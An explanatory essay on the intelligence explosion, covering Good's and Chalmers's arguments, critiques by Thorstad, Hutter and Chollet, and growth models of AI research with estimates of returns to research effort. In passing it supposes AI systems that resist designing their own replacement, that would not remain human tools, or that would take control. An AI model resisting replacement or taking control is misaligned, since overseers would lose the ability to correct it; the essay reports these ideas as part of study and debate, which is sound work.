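# The intelligence explosion and the problem of containing advanced AI

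## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that would follow if AI systems helped to build better AI systems, which in turn helped to build even better ones. The name comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than its makers. The machines it designed would be even better designers, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

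He attached a condition that many retellings drop: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, kept the condition when he quoted the passage. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ended the quotation just before it. So did the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. An essay on Gizmodo pointed out this omission and noted that writers also seldom quote the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

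The full passage suggests that Good thought humanity needed the machine, but that its benefits depended on control. His condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would rely on its cooperation before they could compel it. Good grew gloomier with age. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in an unpublished autobiographical statement in 1998 that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

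### From Turing to the AI companies

The idea took shape over about fifteen years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of the early literature, traces a precursor to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1949 von Neumann described a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, and above which the process can become "explosive". In 1951 Turing expected that machine thinking, once under way, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that machines would at some stage take control. By 1959 Good had written about using a good enough machine to design a better one.

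Three years later, Good (1962) gave his fullest proposal in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times as much, and "the baby Newton" a little more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a cheaper and larger design. Good expected science to move "far faster than has ever occurred before", and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He recognized that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

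Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience as "the Singularity". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had foreseen the runaway growth in intelligence but missed its worst consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, forecast a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete. He went on to argue the case against the economist Robin Hanson in an exchange that fills a book. For a long time, most of this discussion took place outside universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to change that with *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier literature.

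AI companies now pursue the loop openly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Pachocki also calls for extreme caution and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dates in this field deserve some suspicion, since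 the predictions for 1978 and 2021 failed. Still, the people now naming dates run the laboratories that would have to meet them, and they can extrapolate from working systems.

### The parts of an AI system

Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are indeed neural networks. Each is built around a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text or other input. The model predicts what should come next, one small piece of text (a token) at a time.

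A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A computer runs the model on a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Engineers do not write the resulting abilities into the model. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

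This differs a little from Good's picture of a machine that understood its own construction and designed a better one. A neural network can help build a better successor without understanding what any of its own weights do. It can prepare better training data, find a faster training method, write a more precise test, or catch the fault that keeps crashing a run. Someone then has to repeat the training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest runs can take three months or more. The paper's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Pachocki and Clark.

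All of this takes compute, the hardware and processing that companies use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. In most current systems the weights stay fixed once training ends, and copying a model means copying a file. The number of copies that can work at once therefore depends on the available hardware, so compute can in effect substitute for staff. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how many researchers OpenAI's hardware could stand in for. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

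The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's do, and no such system exists yet. It also assumes that the company runs models only for research, leaving no capacity for customers, and a workforce of that size would need much more compute for its experiments. Even so, the estimate explains why people take the loop seriously, because frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, not millions.

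A model on its own only produces text, while an agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work shifted toward agents. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short snippets of code out of a chatbot. They then began using agents that wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents.

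An agent's context window, the amount of text and other material the model can read at once, limits what the agent can take into account at any moment. The window holds the instructions, any documents, and the model's own earlier output in the session. Anything outside the window can affect the model only through the weights or by being brought back in. The window's contents are lost when the session ends, so many agents also have persistent memory, a record they can write in one session and read in a later one. This record is often just a folder of notes, but it can change what an agent does in later sessions without any change to the model's weights.

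### Four claims

People who argue about an intelligence explosion often argue about different things. The introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a sceptic's essay, reports a widespread belief in AI circles that as AI gets better at improving itself there will be a "fast takeoff", also known as "FOOM". That belief packs at least four claims together, each stronger than the one before:

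1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds itself, so that progress keeps accelerating.
3. The process ends in superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task.
4. It happens in months or less, faster than people can check and respond.

A reader can accept claim 1 and reject the other three. Chan and colleagues observe that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. A loop like this can run for decades and produce steady progress, or progress that fades. Claim 2 also requires each round of improvement to add enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next idea. There is now substantial evidence for claim 1 inside AI companies. On claim 2, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer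 systems are probably getting close.

Anthropic sketches three futures that differ roughly by which of these claims hold. In the first, the trend stalls while today's abilities spread through the economy, so claim 1 holds and claim 2 fails. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed so far. In the second, AI does most of the development work and the gains compound, but humans still choose research directions and judge results. Anthropic believes it is probably heading there. AI systems build their own successors only in the third, at a pace that depends on compute and on how fast they find new efficiencies. These forecasts come from a company with a product to sell, though it also says in the same document that it would like the world to have the option of a pause.

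The step from claim 2 to claim 3 can fail as well. Acceleration might hit a limit before it produces a system that is superhuman in every domain, or it might improve some abilities much more than others. Pachocki concedes that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Much of AI research is easy to measure, such as whether the code runs, how long training takes, and what score the model gets. A feedback loop based on those measurements could produce systems far beyond any human at programming and mathematics but much less impressive at, say, judging whether a treaty will hold.

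Claim 4 is about speed. Chalmers, who treats an intelligence explosion as a path from smarter designers to superintelligence, allows decades for the final step, so his version includes claim 3 and leaves claim 4 open. Chan and colleagues instead define the explosion by its speed, as years of advances in months or less, and treat superhuman AI as a probable result. Two people using these different definitions could agree on every fact about the next ten years and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion took place. Most of the urgency behind proposals to contain advanced AI comes from claim 4, because a slower process would leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

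The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes similar trouble. In May 2026, Axios applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, which on its own is claim 1. A month later, Anthropic used it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said that nobody had reached that point. A sense broader than Anthropic's is more useful. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, with or without humans taking part. Claim 2 does not require full autonomy.

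### Software and hardware

AI can improve AI through software or hardware. Chan and colleagues use the term "software advances" for improvements to the data, algorithms, code and working processes of AI research, and "hardware advances" for improvements to the quality or quantity of the machines. The two differ most in how long each round of improvement takes. A company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it has one, but better chips require factories and data centres that take years to build.

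A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from the first route alone, with no growth in computing hardware. Claim 4 depends heavily on this version, because nobody can build a chip factory in a month. A hardware-driven version could still accelerate, as AI helps design chips and perhaps one day supplies the robots that make them. But its early rounds would be slow and would involve construction that outsiders could see.

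Some early forecasts relied on hardware. Chalmers calls this idea a "speed explosion" and credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If processor speed doubles every two years and human-level AI takes over processor design, faster processors make the designers faster, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast was of this type. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, since machines might become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. He also doubted that hardware trends were a good guide to dates, because he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

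Sixteen years later, Pachocki takes nearly the opposite view. He holds that growing computing power drives AI progress and sees new algorithms "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling". If he is right, a company that stopped adding hardware might soon find fewer new algorithms, and an explosion from software alone would be harder to start. Pachocki strongly expects that the present pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, but he also expects computing power to keep growing. The historical record does not settle this question because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, software and compute have advanced together for as long as anyone has measured them. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may therefore have depended on having more machines.

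## The argument from smarter designers to superintelligence

In his short argument for an intelligence explosion, Good explains why the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but not why the improvements should keep coming at the same rate. In 2010 Chalmers rewrote the argument as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step fails. His version is the most explicit case for claim 3, that the process ends in superintelligence.

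### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Three premises connect them:

1. Equivalence: people will build AI before long.
2. Extension: once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
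3. Amplification: once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also carries the words "absent defeaters".

Chalmers defends equivalence mainly by appealing to brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that the evolution of intelligence may need extraordinary luck. Only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so our existence is weak evidence that the task is easy. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Other philosophers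 had argued that a simulated brain might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers set that aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

Whether people can extend human-level AI to greater intelligence depends on the method they use to reach it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Chalmers counts machine learning among the methods that are likely to be extendible. The leading systems of 2026 all come from machine learning, so the premise that AI will come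 from an extendible method is easier to accept now than when he wrote.

Amplification restates Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and enough steps lead to AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio. If each system is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the series reaches superintelligence in 49 generations.

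A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war. Others are motivational. People might refuse to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or the AI systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. But when he raised the possibility of governments preventing AI+ with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

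The "absent defeaters" clause makes the conclusion a claim about what AI systems could do, which is weaker than a forecast. Containment is a deliberate attempt to supply a defeater. The clause also makes the argument harder to refute. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. A lack of chips could therefore stop an intelligence explosion without showing that any of his premises was false.

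### The proportionality thesis

The induction works only if each gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption a proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial in the argument. He shows how it could fail with a series in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every system in that series is more intelligent than its creator, but the gains multiply out to 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, so intelligence never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level.

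| Generation | Intelligence if every gain is 10% | Intelligence if the gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Intelligence can therefore improve forever without rising more than about 21% above where it began. Even improvement without a ceiling need not be explosive. If the first generation gained 10%, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold increase would take more than 10¹⁹ generations.

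The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near an upper limit. He also doubts that designers would get stuck at a point where every small change makes a system worse, since they can jump to a very different design that looks promising. He argues against diminishing returns on the grounds that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". A 10% gain might therefore lead to a next gain of more than 10%.

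For his argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. That is a much weaker requirement than holding for all possible systems or forever, though 49 generations of undiminished gains is still a lot to expect of any technology.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. She or he defined a superteacher as a teacher better at teaching than any existing one. Training teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Both points are specific to teaching, so the form of Good's argument is not enough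 to prove its conclusion without a reason to think that designing AI is different. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on this question of proportionality, because he suspected that the whole argument depended on it.

### An explosion without a single "intelligence"

Some critics deny that "intelligence" is a single thing that can be measured and compared across humans and machines. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that does not rely on the concept. It involves a self-amplifying capacity, G, and another capacity that people care about, H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some form of reasoning.

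Let G(x) be system x's level of the capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying if humans can create a system with more G than they have, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G. Suppose the best system humans can build has δ times their own level of G. That system can build one with at least δ times its own level, so after n generations the level is at least δⁿ times the human one.

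The link to H can be looser. H can rise much more slowly than G, as long as a high enough G makes any level of H attainable. In one of Chalmers's examples, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows by 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations instead of 49. The systems with high G need not have H themselves, as long as they can create other systems that do. Chalmers doubts that better designers would be happier, but they might be better at designing happy systems.

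This version fits what AI companies are doing better than the original does, because programming is a large part of the work they are automating. It also allows for an explosion in which G rises sharply but H barely changes, because the two are only weakly correlated. Chalmers called the strength of these correlations a "substantive open question".

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

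The philosopher David Thorstad grants Chalmers much, including general intelligence and the possibility that machines will approach the human level, but he objects to the claim about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes the hypothesis to require accelerating growth that continues until AI systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Fast growth often stops well short of that. A famous 1960 model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if past trends continued, but in 2026 the population is about eight billion.

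His opening objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It is strongest against claim 4, which concerns speed. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for an intelligence explosion, though twenty years would fit within Chalmers's "soon after". Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply directly to critics such as Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

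Thorstad next compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself. But the loop also adds researchers, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models favourable to the hypothesis already include falling productivity. Claim 2 depends on whether the added researchers make up for that fall, and there are ways to measure this.

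Bottlenecks could also limit how quickly AI improves. If engineers speed up the part of a program that takes nine-tenths of its running time but cannot change the rest, the whole program runs at most ten times faster. They could then work on the remaining tenth if it is software, but a mine, a power station or a chip factory is harder to speed up.

Physical limits also stop many growth processes, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. But a limit on intelligence defeats Chalmers's argument only if it is close to the human level, and nobody has shown that it is. Limits on transistors also don't determine how much software can improve.

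The last of the five objections is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The apparent slowness depends partly on the scale used, since a fixed gain in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning. The objection is also about how much extra hardware improves performance, whereas the proportionality thesis is about how much extra intelligence improves design ability. The objection does make extra hardware alone a less promising route, because successors that relied on it would need enormous amounts.

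Thorstad's most damaging criticism is of the evidence for proportionality. The comparison with Turing covers only the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is not evidence about the fortieth generation. It also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they were much less capable of designing a computer. These criticisms succeed, but they show that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false, and Chalmers himself had claimed only a prima facie case.

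Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers more detailed support, but Thorstad finds a similar gap there. Bostrom argues that each improvement might become easier as a system grows more capable. To illustrate, he supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and improvements in software. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more.

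### Thinking faster and thinking better

A machine could outdo people because it thinks better or merely because it thinks faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with most of Chalmers's reasoning but asks what would explode. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If better hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. Humans looking in can no longer follow the activity and may not recognise it as intelligent. Using the hardware to add more minds instead makes no individual cleverer.

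Hutter also takes seriously the idea that intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and extra intelligence cannot improve on it. He and a colleague had proposed a formal measure that scores an agent between zero and one according to its expected success across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. One theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score, though no real computer could run it. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

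In his 2012 reply, Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second the work that hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years to build the first atomic bomb. Such a being would be far beyond humans even if its individual thoughts were no deeper than theirs. Hutter's own analysis partly supports this. He argues that if an agent speeds up while its environment does not, its decisions become more intelligent from the environment's point of view. The difference between faster and better thinking may matter little to people outside the machine, who would have to oversee it.

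According to the same analysis, speed also has a drawback, because a faster agent receives less new information per thought. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a training run to finish. Hutter judged that an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. If he is right, better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. He did not prove this, but AI companies can now test parts of the claim by measuring how much they gain from better algorithms.

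### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating intelligence as a property of an isolated brain or program. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's main points, that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck. Chollet holds that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. He does not deny that AI can speed up research or that systems can improve themselves. In a podcast clip, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress Is Not Exponential*, he argues that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

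Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky answered, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that this describes well how a human looks to a chimpanzee. The answer shows that differences in intelligence can matter enormously, but it does not remove the bottleneck, since humans also needed a long history of accumulated culture to become so powerful. Chalmers's reply to earlier critics who stressed culture and embodiment is more useful here. If a body, companions and a culture are essential to intelligence, he says, people can give them to an AI. Today's language models already learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they begin with part of the civilisation Chollet has in mind. AI research also has an unusually convenient environment, because many of its experiments consist of running code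 on a company's own machines.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take the idea that intelligence is social further than Chollet does, but draw almost the opposite conclusion. They expect an intelligence explosion and say it has in a sense begun, but they reject the idea of one giant mind improving itself. Earlier leaps in intelligence, they argue, came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their economic effects, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents.

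Evans and colleagues find the same pattern inside individual models. Models trained to reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1, produce something like an argument between several points of view before they answer. Nobody trained them to do this, but it emerged when training rewarded correct answers, and the models did better on hard problems when the researchers amplified it. They take this as evidence that reasoning is social even within a single mind. But if one model can contain a debate, a single company or machine could have a great deal of intelligence even if intelligence is social. Chalmers's induction also works if each AIₙ is a team of agents that can assemble a better team, rather than one mind.

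Hutter saw no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the result is. This matters for the estimate that OpenAI's hardware could stand in for millions of researchers, since many of them would be copies of the same model. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini considered a company that could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava. The copies would start with identical ideas, but they could retrain and develop different ones. A company that hired ordinary staff instead would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. He concluded that twice as many copies would contribute roughly twice as much research. A commenter agreed for the first few Avas but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory" whose researchers all had the same blind spots. This worry seems stronger as the number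 of copies grows, because two Avas can probably find separate things to do, while a million might keep overlooking the same idea.

### The "self" in self-improvement

The critic Eryk Salvaggio makes a related point about present-day AI agents, which are often many instances of one model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. An AI company's research process has many parts, and automating any of them requires a signal that can replace human judgement there. Salvaggio argues that much recent progress comes from training on tasks such as coding, where a program can supply that signal, and that this progress won't necessarily extend to everything else self-improvement requires. A closed loop without varied input would amplify its own output, like a microphone too close to its loudspeaker.

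The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers build other, better AI systems, from a "hard" kind, in which a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. Chalmers's induction needs only the easy kind, because each system only has to create the next. The loop in an AI company also takes in information from outside the model through experiments. A failed training run, for example, can show that an idea was wrong no matter how many copies of the model believed in it.

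Salvaggio's worry about judgement is harder to dismiss. He describes a study that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the human researchers to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but did poorly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to start again. The study covered particular models in one year, and later models may do better. It still offers a concrete way to test the proportionality thesis, because a successor that writes code twice as fast but is no better at deciding what to try has not doubled its ability to design the next system.

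## The mathematics of accelerating improvement

Chalmers's argument depends on gains in design ability carrying over in full from one generation to the next, but he gave no way to measure whether they do. A model from economics provides one by reducing claim 2, that the speed-up is self-reinforcing, to a condition on one number, r, which several groups have tried to estimate from the history of AI.

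### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the central equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI research it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

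The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate, so economists usually take λ to be 1 or less. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The other exponent, β (beta), accounts for ideas getting harder to find, the effect that Thorstad compared to fishing out a pond. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

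(dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.4 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of A lowers this growth rate by about 24%.

With a fixed staff, then, percentage growth keeps falling. Jones's explanation for the economy was that better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers. AI offers a shortcut, because more efficient software does more research on the same machines. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, running on an amount of compute C. The labour they supply is the compute multiplied by the efficiency, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

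dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

A software-driven intelligence explosion has to happen with C fixed, so the shape of the growth depends only on the exponent of A. If λ is larger than β, that exponent is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. Researchers usually write the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. The two numbers can differ, but both are above 1 when λ is larger than β and below 1 when λ is smaller.

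### A worked example

Suppose A is growing at a rate that would double it every six months if the rate stayed constant. AI systems then take over all the research, with no new hardware. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, so that r is 1.5. Each doubling of A doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while the harder ideas multiply it by 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises by 15%, and the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, r falls to 0.75. The harder ideas then multiply the growth rate by 0.57, which more than cancels the effect of the extra labour, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

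Solving the equation gives a time of (1 − 2^(−n(λ−β))) / (g(λ−β)) months for n doublings, where g is the starting growth rate, here (ln 2)/6 ≈ 0.1155 per month.

| Doublings | Rise in A | Months if r = 1.5 | Months at a constant rate (r = 1) | Months if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 10.5 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 21.6 | 30 | 43.3 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 32.5 | 60 | 129.8 |
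| 20 | about a million-fold | 40.6 | 120 | 649 |

Ten doublings take five years at the constant rate, less than three years if r is 1.5, and almost eleven years if r is 0.75. Even in the slowest case AI never stops improving, although a millionfold gain takes 54 years. In the fastest case, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that any number of doublings fits into 43.3 months, at which point the model's A is infinite. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular growth.

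After two doublings, the fast and slow cases in the table are only about three months apart, so a year of data would do little to distinguish them unless the measurements were very good.

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not by how much. That depends on the difference between the exponents, because each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ were 1.2 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.5, but ten doublings would take 20 months instead of 32.

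### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. If A has grown at a steady percentage rate, the extra labour must have just made up for the growing difficulty of new ideas. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging this gives:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of research labour)

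So r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research input.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this reasoning to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They used the number of papers in each subfield as a proxy for research effort, and measured output with existing estimates of how quickly algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only one entirely above 1.

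Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these data are rough. Language models rely on "residual connections", a design feature that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out that earlier work. Research effort outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than effort inside them, and including it would mean fewer doublings of input for the same progress, and therefore a higher r. The output data are even sparser, with a single average rate of progress for each subfield, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that the rate was constant.

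Another estimate of r uses OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers. Over that period, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, based on an estimate of research budgets, r is about 0.96. This is below the threshold of 1, whereas the estimate from counting papers was above it.

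Other estimates straddle it too. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the doubling times of software progress in several domains with the growth of research inputs and found a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used computer vision, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used chess programs. The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also collects most of the earlier ones.

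| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |

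Most of the central values are above 1, but this is weaker support than it looks, because two of the rows use computer vision and some of the same people worked on several of the estimates. Chess has the lowest estimate and the best output data, since engine ratings record progress over time instead of giving one average rate. Chess may be a poor guide to language models, but relying on the higher values means relying on domains with worse data.

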